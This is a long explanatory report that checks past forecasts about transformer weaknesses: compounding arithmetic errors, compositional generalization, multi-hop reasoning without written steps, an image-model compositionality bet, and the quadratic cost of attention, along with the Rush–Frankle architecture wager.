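Close carries also offer a way to test the argument behind LeCun's forecast. LeCun (2024) presented it on a slide for a talk at Harvard. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

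P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. The slide calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and cites *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 study of tasks with many steps. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes errors are independent and the model cannot recover from them.

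The formula suits addition without written steps, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong and the model has no chance to correct it. Bie and colleagues applied the formula to close carries instead of tokens. They assumed that the model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability p, regardless of the others, and makes no other mistakes. The model then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, for example, it gets 46% of sums with 15 close carries right.

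To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate, so only the position of the first mistake tested the formula. Under the formula, the probability that a model handles exactly i close carries correctly before its first mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. This fitted Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, particularly well, but fitted several other models less well because they were less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry. The results support the assumption of independent errors, but they do not directly measure how accuracy falls as n grows, because every sum had the same number of close carries.

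Even where the formula fits, the weakness need not be permanent. Only about a fifth of the columns in a random sum produce a close carry, so n can be much smaller than the number of tokens. Better training can reduce p, and a model that writes out its reasoning can detect and correct a mistake.

Lee's room-swap test shows how far a forecast based on the formula can go wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote nearly 28,000 reasoning tokens for 1,000 swaps and got every document right. If each token had carried an independent 0.1% risk of an irreversible error, the chance of getting one such document right would have been about one in a trillion. The model must therefore make errors much less often than that, or be able to recover from them.

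### The verdict on arithmetic

As of December 2026, the limitation is fixed only in practice. A model that can run code can calculate exactly with numbers far longer than most people ever need, if it uses the tool and copies the result correctly. The best models can probably also multiply numbers of up to nine digits by writing out the steps. Under the strict reading, transformers have learned four- and five-digit multiplication in the laboratory, but only with training designed for it.

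| Forecast | Practical reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Predictions for GPT-N*, 2020: arithmetic will improve with size | Right | Right for short sums |
| Gates, March 2023: largely fixed within two years | Right if tools count | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2024: errors not fixable without a major redesign | Wrong for arithmetic | Wrong for short products in the laboratory, open for general models |
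| Marcus, October 2023: language models remain stuck on their own | Probably wrong up to nine digits, open beyond that | Wrong for short products in the laboratory, open for general models |
| Bai and colleagues, 2025: a generic solution will come | No deadline, not yet | No deadline, not yet |

Whether Gates's forecast came true depends most on the scoring rule. ChatGPT had been able to run Python code since 2023, so users who relied on that could get exact answers well before March 2025. Without tools, o1 still had trouble multiplying long numbers four months before the deadline. Anyone who took "largely fixed" to mean that the model itself could calculate reliably would have good reason to call the forecast wrong.

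## Combining known parts in new ways

Someone who knows the words "red", "ball", "blue" and "cube" can picture a red ball on a blue cube without ever having seen one. The meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, a property philosophers call compositionality. Since the 1980s, critics have argued that neural networks cannot handle compositionality properly. Their opponents have usually answered that some network already does, or that the next one will.

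Researchers test compositionality in at least three ways. They may put known words into new combinations, for example by telling a network to "jump twice" when it has seen "jump" only on its own. They may ask a question that requires combining facts, such as "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" Or they may ask an image model for several objects with different properties and check whether each object has the right ones. The results differ so much between tests that each test has to be judged separately.

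### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the classic criticism in 1988. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they attacked connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of simple connected units. Their main argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
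2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences do.
3. Connectionist networks have no such parts to rearrange. One unit can activate another, but a unit that stands for a whole thought contains no smaller piece that stands for John.
4. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought. At most, such a network could serve as the hardware for a system that works with structured symbols.

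To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers don't have gaps like that.

They also discussed people's apparent ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences, but did not rely on it because connectionists disputed it. In that discussion they wrote that a network cannot expand its memory without changing its structure, since new units bring new connections. That was a fair description of the networks of 1988, but it doesn't fit the transformer, which stores more tokens as a text grows while its weights stay the same.

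Most of the replies were about the third step. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument proves too much, because it makes no exception for a network that imitates an ordinary computer. Both sides agreed that a network can do this, and an ordinary computer can work with structured symbols. Chalmers thought the mistake came from reasoning about networks with one unit per concept. If single units stand for John, loving and the girl, then "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate the same three units. But if each concept is a pattern across many units, the pattern can change with the concept's role in the sentence.

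The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had already shown one way to do this. Each word and each role gets a list of numbers, and the network multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list. Let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1), and let the lover be (1, 0) and the loved one (0, 1). Adding up the products for each sentence gives

John loves the girl: (1, 0, 0, 1)

The girl loves John: (0, 1, 1, 0)

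The two sentences now look different, although the network built both from the same lists for John and the girl.

Chalmers acknowledged that patterns of this kind allow compositionality without guaranteeing it, but wrote that some newer networks had already achieved it. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) was more cautious, noting that people had proposed quite a number of models as answers to the 1988 challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether the models met it. Neither side could be proved wrong because there was no agreed test.

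### New combinations of known words

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether recurrent networks could combine known parts in new ways. Their benchmark, SCAN, pairs 20,910 short commands with the actions that carry them out. For example, the correct output for "jump twice and walk" is JUMP JUMP WALK. They trained the networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest, counting an answer as correct only if every action was right. Accuracy depended almost entirely on which commands were held back.

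| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Combinations that include "turn left" | about 90% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations that include "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had learned "jump" on its own and had seen commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but they could not work out "jump twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn said people don't have this kind of gap. "Turn left" was much easier because the networks had practised producing the same action in many other commands, such as "walk left".

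Five years later, Lake and Baroni largely removed this failure by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small tasks. Each task had its own invented rules, a few worked examples, and new instructions to interpret. Word meanings changed between tasks, so the network couldn't rely on memorising them and had to learn to infer meanings from the examples and use them in new combinations.

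Lake and Baroni then compared the network with 25 people on instructions made of nonsense words, to which the correct response was a row of coloured circles. The people got about 81% right and the network about 82%. When Lake and Baroni applied the same method to SCAN, the network made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands but got all the commands with longer outputs wrong.

The architecture could therefore combine known words, but ordinary training had not taught it to. The new training was a limited fix, because it gave the network a great deal of practice at the skill the test measured, and that skill did not extend to longer outputs.

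Denny Zhou and colleagues reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that a large language model descended from GPT-3 could solve at least 99% of every version of SCAN, including the one with longer outputs. They gave it 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those first. SCAN had been public for more than four years, so the model may have seen it in training. But the same model got only 16% right with ordinary chain-of-thought examples, so it had evidently not memorised the answers.

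SCAN is now too easy to separate the leading models. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder test, made up of coloured-grid puzzles in which solvers have to infer several rules from examples and combine them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Models have also improved at answering without a written chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (September 2026) includes a version of ARC-AGI-2 that requires a single-token answer, on which GPT-5.5 got 1% right and GPT-6 Astra got 55%.

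For short commands, the verdict as of December 2026 is "fixed under both", at least for transformers. The 2023 network had a standard architecture and wrote no intermediate steps. The fix came five years after the first SCAN results and 35 years after Fodor and Pylyshyn's article. Commands that need longer outputs than those in training fall under length generalization, where the verdict was less favourable.

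### Matching patterns from training

A network that passes such tests might still be reusing pieces of its training data. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), which LeCun cited for the argument about compounding errors, Nouha Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers handle multi-step problems this way. They used long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a task of picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two adjacent ones. They drew each problem as a graph, with intermediate results as nodes and arrows from each result to those that depend on it.

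GPT-3, after extra training on up to 1.8 million examples of a task, did very well on new problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues checked how much of each problem's calculation graph had occurred in the training examples with the same numbers. The overlap was greater for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong. They concluded that transformers reduce reasoning to "linearized subgraph matching", meaning that they recognise stretches of calculation from training, and do not necessarily learn a general procedure.

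The overlap supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a network that had partly learned the real procedure would probably also do best on the steps it had practised most. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, though that failure could also come from positions the network wasn't trained on, as in the addition experiments.

Even if the explanation is correct, it does not justify the forecast people often based on it, that language models would keep failing at long problems. A model that recognises only one familiar step at a time can still solve a long problem if it can write down its results, as in Lee's room-swap test. Without written steps, models still do badly on logic puzzles, but they are improving. On a set from the publisher Puzzle Baron, accuracy rose from 3% for GPT-5.5 to 35% for GPT-6 Astra.

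### Chaining facts without written steps

Ofir Press, who had developed the ALiBi position encoding, and colleagues examined a simpler kind of composition in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They wrote thousands of questions that combine two facts, such as the calling code of the country where a celebrity was born. Researchers call these two-hop questions. The compositionality gap measures how often a model knows both facts and still gets the combined question wrong:

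gap = two-hop questions answered wrongly, with both facts known / all two-hop questions with both facts known

In the GPT-3 family, this gap stayed at roughly 40% as the models grew. Larger models knew more individual facts, but their ability to combine them did not catch up. The gap narrowed when the model wrote out the intermediate questions and answered them in turn.

Small models still show about the same gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights on 20 questions that each combined two facts. Qwen3-1.7B recalled all 40 facts but correctly answered only 12 of the 20 combined questions, a gap of 40%. With a different phrasing it answered 14, a gap of 30%. A typical mistake was to stop after the first fact and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

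A model can also answer correctly without combining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because it has often seen that country mentioned with Johansson, without working out the year. They therefore left out questions in which the starting point, such as Johansson, and the answer might have appeared together in training.

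Another way to exclude shortcuts is to invent the facts. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught made-up facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could not combine two invented facts without written steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Their ability to combine facts therefore depended on how they had learned them.

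The order of a network's layers helps explain this. According to research reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the lower layers find the linking item, such as Denmark, and the upper layers use it to retrieve the second fact. If the network has stored Denmark's capital only in its lower layers, the pass is already beyond those layers when it identifies Denmark. If the model writes "Denmark", the next pass starts again from the lowest layer and can easily find the capital.

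More training does not always fix the problem. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found that models recalled single facts about invented people almost perfectly, but their two-hop answers were no better than chance for people absent from the two-hop training examples. Neither adding two-hop questions to the final stage of training nor using larger models changed that. The paper attributes the failure to what the models saw in the main stage of training rather than to a lack of capacity. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), did get small transformers to learn chains of two to four facts, but the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain, while the number of layers needed grew only linearly.

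Researchers have also tried to repair the weakness directly. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed a looped transformer, which gives the lower layers another chance to retrieve a fact. Another method keeps the architecture and adds a training task in which the network maps each linking item to itself. This encourages the network to represent Denmark the same way when it ends one fact as when it begins the next.

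*Physics of Language Models* (2026) shows that general training achieves little at moderate scale. In the test, a model reads the birth years of three people, reads that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and must give the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time. Even with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, only the transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

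### The largest models, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao forecast that future language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. To make this testable, Gao opened a Manifold question on whether a large transformer could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died, without written steps. The terms on the page, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, required a model "recognizable as a transformer" but allowed minor changes to the architecture.

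In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered Gao's question correctly in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got that right 80% of the time, while Opus 4.5 always got it wrong. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's forecast was wrong and that both questions should resolve as "yes".

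A model could get one question right by luck, so Greenblatt also wrote several hundred others, such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" The table shows the share that each model got right without writing out steps.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Progress was also uneven, since the newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Gemini's result is less certain than the others. Users cannot switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong.

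The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini got only 46% of the two-hop questions right. Like the spaces between digits in the multiplication experiment, the numbers give the network extra positions at which to compute. Because the numbers are part of the input, the network writes nothing before its answer, so the method arguably satisfies the strict reading.

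A much larger jump came in September 2026. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 prompts, many of them newly written. In one, the model had to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in that person's surname, and answer with the element that has this atomic number. Subramani then added steps to the problem by describing Belgrade more and more indirectly.

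| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's records showed no hidden reasoning tokens in any of these tests. Since Subramani had just made up many of the questions, GPT-6 Astra probably had not seen them in training. This is good evidence against the idea that such models only repeat combinations they have seen before, though accuracy falls quickly as the chain gets longer.

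Whether this also refutes a forecast about transformers depends on how GPT-6 Astra works. Subramani assumes that it is a looped transformer and doubts whether that would be too big a change for Gao's terms. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (2026), calls the accounts of its architecture rumours. Gao's deadline had passed anyway, but the market, which should have closed long before, was still open in September at 68%. Nobody had resolved it, although the question had exact wording, a date and a test.

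The jump also upset a forecast based on a trend. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), measured how long people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without written steps. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Extending that trend gave about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. The September estimate for GPT-6 Astra was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and even its lower limit of 8 minutes was more than a year ahead of the trend. The range is rough because the model got nearly everything right on ten of the tests and the researchers had to assume how it would do on harder ones.

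The verdict on chained facts is "fixed only in practice". Models that can write out their steps can look up one fact at a time, as experiments by Press and colleagues showed in 2022. Under the strict reading, the best models can now chain a few facts, but not reliably. The finding that the gap does not shrink with scale was accurate for GPT-3 and still holds for many small models. It would have been wrong as a forecast about the largest models, although their developers have not published enough to show whether size, training data or a new architecture caused the improvement.

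### The image bet, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2, released in 2022, often drew everything a user asked for but mixed up what belonged to what. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected such problems to "go away with a few months of future research".

A commenter called Vitor disagreed. Vitor thought the failures showed that these systems lacked an internal model of the world, and pointed out that language models also did well only when a request left plenty of room for interpretation. Vitor also reminded Alexander of an earlier forecast of language model size that had turned out far too high. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," Vitor wrote, meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

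They bet $100 in June 2022. Alexander would choose the best image model available on 1 June 2025 and give it five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, showing a woman with a raven that sits on her shoulder and has a key in its beak
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
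- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one image that was correct in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Alexander judged that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen could not be used to draw people, so the prompts used robots instead, and Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer.

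Many readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI models, asked ten of its raters to judge the images. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The raters split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge concluded that only the cat had clearly passed, and Alexander withdrew the claim. Surge expected models to get all five prompts right "soon".

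Forecasters then underestimated how strict the judging would be. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) required the approval of Edwin Chen of Surge. The question shows a community forecast of 90%, but Chen passed DALL-E 3 on only two prompts. The question therefore resolved as "no", giving that forecast a Brier score of 0.81.

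| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

People still disagreed about the score late in the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a forum post, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, one more than Alexander did. The disagreement ended when GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and Alexander announced the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

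### What the wording decided

Alexander won the bet because it allowed three years, but the original forecast of "a few months" was wrong. No model passed by Surge's standard within a few months, and the first undisputed score of three came after about two and a half years.

The passing score also favoured Alexander. Suppose a model gets any one image right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten is right is

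1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

If q is 20%, this comes to 89% per prompt, and the chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is about 99%. The same model would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting all five right on the first try. An unreliable model could therefore have easily met the terms of the bet, although GPT-4o was much more reliable than that.

Vitor had doubted that anyone would "truly" solve the problem, but accepted a bet on five particular prompts. Marcus made this gap the main objection in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), agreeing that Alexander had won but denying that image models had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row on a new prompt with five figures, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without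 wheels.

Training on the five prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Marcus found that GPT-4o also succeeded with a nightclub scene of a scientist holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. But Alexander's own results support the wider point, since GPT-4o could not correctly draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expected models to overcome it by drawing one part at a time and checking the prompt as they went.

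The bet did not specify how the problem had to be solved. Alexander had taken Imagen's early results as evidence that scale and normal progress were enough. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The success came with a change of architecture, so it does not show that a larger DALL-E 2 would have been enough. It is also evidence against the view of commenters who had told Alexander that the solution would have to go beyond language models altogether.

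Image models have improved further since. In 2022, Marcus used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of what they could not draw. Willison (2026) shows an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. A single picture is little evidence of how often the model would fail.

For the five prompts, the limitation was fixed in practice by June 2025. For image prompts in general, the verdict as of December 2026 is "reduced", because the improvement is obvious but there is no measured success rate on new, complicated prompts. The strict reading hardly applies, because these models need many passes to draw any picture. Marcus has offered Alexander another bet, predicting that counterexamples "will still be easy to find at the end of 2027". Before betting, they would have to agree on who writes the prompts, how many objects the prompts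 may contain, and how many failures would count as "easy to find".

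## The cost of attention and the search for a replacement

A transformer may handle a long text well, but the computation that attention needs grows much faster than the length of the text. This limitation differs from the weaknesses described so far, which are tasks that networks get wrong. Since about 2018, researchers have looked for a design that needs less computation, and since 2022 theorists have published proofs that any equally capable design must need nearly as much. In October 2026, the assumption behind most of those proofs turned out to be false.

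### Where the square comes from

For every token, attention computes three lists of numbers: a query and a key, which it uses for comparisons, and a value, which holds the information to mix. The output for the token at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ is the score for tokens i and j. The network multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the key and adds up the products. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total gives each token's share.

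Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, count the operations in each step. With n tokens and d numbers in each query, computing the scores takes about n² × d multiplications. The exponentials and the divisions take about n² operations each, and mixing the values takes roughly another n² × d.

| | Short text | Long text | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
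| Tokens | 2,048 | 1,000,000 | 488 times |
| Pairs to compare | 4.2 million | 1 trillion | 238,000 times |

A language model in which tokens attend only to earlier ones compares about half as many pairs in both cases, so the number of pairs still grows by the same factor. If the comparisons took a millisecond for the short text, they would take about four minutes for the long one.

The total bill grows less than this, because the rest of the network does a fixed amount of work per token. In a standard layer, that work comes to about 12w² multiplications, where w is the length of the list that represents each token. Attention adds about n × w per token, since each token has n/2 earlier ones on average and needs both a score and a share of the mixing for each. The ratio is therefore

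attention / everything else ≈ n / 12w

In a standard transformer with GPT-3's width of 12,288, attention adds only 1.4% to the rest of the computation at 2,048 tokens. The two are equal at about 147,000 tokens, and at a million, attention takes nearly seven times as much computation as everything else. Going from 2,048 tokens to a million multiplies the total by about 3,700, not the 238,000 that purely quadratic growth would give. That is still a large increase, but the difference helps explain why developers could tolerate the quadratic term for so long.

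Attention also takes memory, because the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens to produce the next one. For a model with 70 billion weights processing a million tokens, they take up about 320 gigabytes, according to the 2026 essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. The memory required grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but 320 gigabytes is more than most hardware can hold.

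### Cheaper attention, 2018 to 2023

GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens was too low for a book chapter, and a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 positions. Researchers tried four main ways around the limit.

Sparse attention skips most pairs of tokens. If each token attends to only 512 others, a million tokens require 512 million comparisons instead of a trillion. Longformer and Big Bird used fixed patterns, mostly of nearby tokens, while Reformer grouped tokens that were likely to match. These methods may skip the one relevant token.

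Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product of two separate lists, φ(q) · φ(k). The network can then change the order of the calculation:

Σⱼ (φ(q) · φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = φ(q) · Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) vⱼ

The sum on the right does not involve the query, so the network can compute it once and use it for every token, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to n. But no finite list reproduces the exponential exactly. Duman Keles and colleagues approximate it with the first few terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + …, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of terms. If a query has 64 numbers, the squared term needs 4,096 products and the cubed term 262,144. The sum is also a memory of fixed size, so the bound on copying applies to it.

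Recurrent approaches carry information from one stretch of text to the next. Transformer-XL kept internal results from the previous segment, and state space models dropped attention altogether. Retrieval keeps most of the text in a database and fetches a few passages as needed, which works only if the search finds the right ones.

By the middle of 2023 there were dozens of such designs, but none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. The number of proposals in 2020 had therefore not been a sign that a replacement was close. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, note that the approximate methods were often less accurate and that their speed gains did not seem to carry over to large inputs. Duman Keles and colleagues had noticed that most of the papers reported the time saved, but few gave any bound on the error.

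### How context windows grew anyway

GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens in 2020, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million in February 2024. As far as outsiders can tell, developers achieved most of this growth while keeping ordinary attention and making it run better.

The best-known improvement is FlashAttention, from 2022. The straightforward method writes the whole table of scores to a chip's main memory and reads it back, and moving the numbers can take longer than calculating them. For a million tokens, the table would fill two terabytes at two bytes per score. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory and keeps only running totals for each token. It produces the same answer, apart from rounding, but makes just as many comparisons, so Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, do not count it as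 progress on the quadratic growth itself. Developers handled the remaining growth with more and faster chips.

Kinds of attention that need less computation then came back in large models. DeepSeek 3.2 learns which earlier tokens to ignore, which greatly reduces the computation for long texts, according to *The Post-Transformer Era* in the newsletter genfutures. It still gives every earlier token a quick score, so a small part of the computation grows quadratically with the length of the text. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Jamba, a hybrid model with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, handles 256,000 tokens at three times the speed of Mixtral, a comparable transformer.

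These savings are large, but for hybrids they are a constant factor. Keeping attention in a quarter of the layers cuts the comparisons to a quarter. Since doubling the text quadruples the comparisons, the hybrid can process a text twice as long with the same number of them. With attention in one layer in eight, the text can be 2.8 times as long. Someone who dismissed the efficient designs in 2023 was right about that year's models but wrong about those of 2025, which successfully used the same ideas alongside attention rather than in place of it.

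### The Rush–Frankle wager

The computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush bet that it won't.

The usual argument for Frankle's side is about money and habit. A trader on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* doubted that leading laboratories would risk a large training run on a new architecture. In *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold market on the wager, another trader sold a position on Rush's side, believing that researchers were turning from architectures to better reinforcement learning. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* argues that transformers won because they ran well on parallel chips, and that any successor must do the same. It also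 cites a survey that found no non-transformers among the top ten models on each major benchmark.

Rush's side can point to the cost of long inputs and to steady progress by the alternatives. A comment on Metaculus mentioned Eagle 7B, a recurrent model that beat some transformers on benchmarks. The essay quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he would bet that somebody will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Nobody can score that forecast because Altman gave no date.

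The odds have moved towards Frankle. The question was posted on Metaculus in May 2024, and by October of that year 13 forecasters gave "yes" a 72% chance. The forecast was 90% in February 2025 and 98%, from 19 forecasters, on 22 November 2025, the latest figure available. On Manifold, "yes" rose from 56% in August 2025 to 64% on 19 April 2026.

A 98% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0004 if the answer is yes and 0.96 if it is no, while a 64% forecast gets 0.13 or 0.41. With less than four weeks left, yes looks very likely, and most of the remaining doubt is about what the judges will accept as a transformer.

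### What counts as transformer-like

When Frankle and Rush made the bet, most models either used attention throughout or didn't use it at all. Hybrids, which use attention in only some layers, blurred that distinction. One of the first questions on the Manifold page was how the judges would treat Jamba, a hybrid. Another was about mixtures of experts, models that use only some of their parts for each token. A trader who asked Rush reported that such a model counts as a transformer as long as its experts are transformers.

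Other prediction markets use different definitions of a transformer. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model qualifies if it passes information between tokens mainly through attention, and linear attention counts. Qwen3-Next qualifies because its other layers use a form of linear attention. Jamba qualifies only if Mamba is also a form of linear attention. There is a mathematical case for counting it, since Mamba is a state space model and researchers proved in 2024 that state space models and attention can be two ways of writing the same computation. But if Mamba counts, almost any rival would also count as a transformer, and Rush's side of the bet would be nearly impossible to win.

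Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is stricter and requires multi-head self-attention at the core of the architecture. If a model used attention in only one layer in eight, a judge would have to decide whether that counts as the core. The 2026 market mentioned above avoids part of the problem by resolving as "yes" if the contest is too close to call, but its traders still asked whether Mamba is a transformer.

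For a bettor, "a fixed-memory model without attention will lead" and "standard attention will be in the minority" are separate forecasts, because a hybrid model could make the second true while the first stays false.

### The proofs that attention must be quadratic

The theorists' argument starts from k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether N yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most k of the variables. Trying all settings takes 2ᴺ steps. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), no algorithm can do much better: for every ε above zero, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)N) steps.

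A second puzzle, the Orthogonal Vectors problem, connects this to attention. Given two lists of n rows of 0s and 1s, the task is to find one row from each list such that no column has a 1 in both rows. The obvious method checks all n² pairs.

The variables of a 40-variable k-SAT puzzle can be split into two groups of 20, each with 2²⁰, or about a million, possible settings. Each setting gets a row with one column per condition, with a 0 if the setting satisfies that condition by itself and a 1 if it does not. If a row from one group and a row from the other have no 1 in the same column, their settings together satisfy every condition. With N variables, each group has n = 2^(N/2) rows, so a method that found such a pair in n^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which would contradict SETH for large enough k.

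Duman Keles and colleagues completed the chain with a closely related puzzle, which asks whether any pair of rows, one from each list, has a 1 in both rows in at least t columns. They used the rows of one list as queries and the rows of the other, multiplied by a constant C, as keys. A pair with 1s in common in s columns then adds exp(Cs) to the query's total. If no pair reaches t, every total is at most n × exp(C(t − 1)). If some pair does, at least one total is exp(Ct) or more. They set C to twice the logarithm of n, so with a million rows, a total that includes a matching pair is at least a million times larger than any total could be if there were no match. An algorithm that computed these totals in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve the puzzle just as fast.

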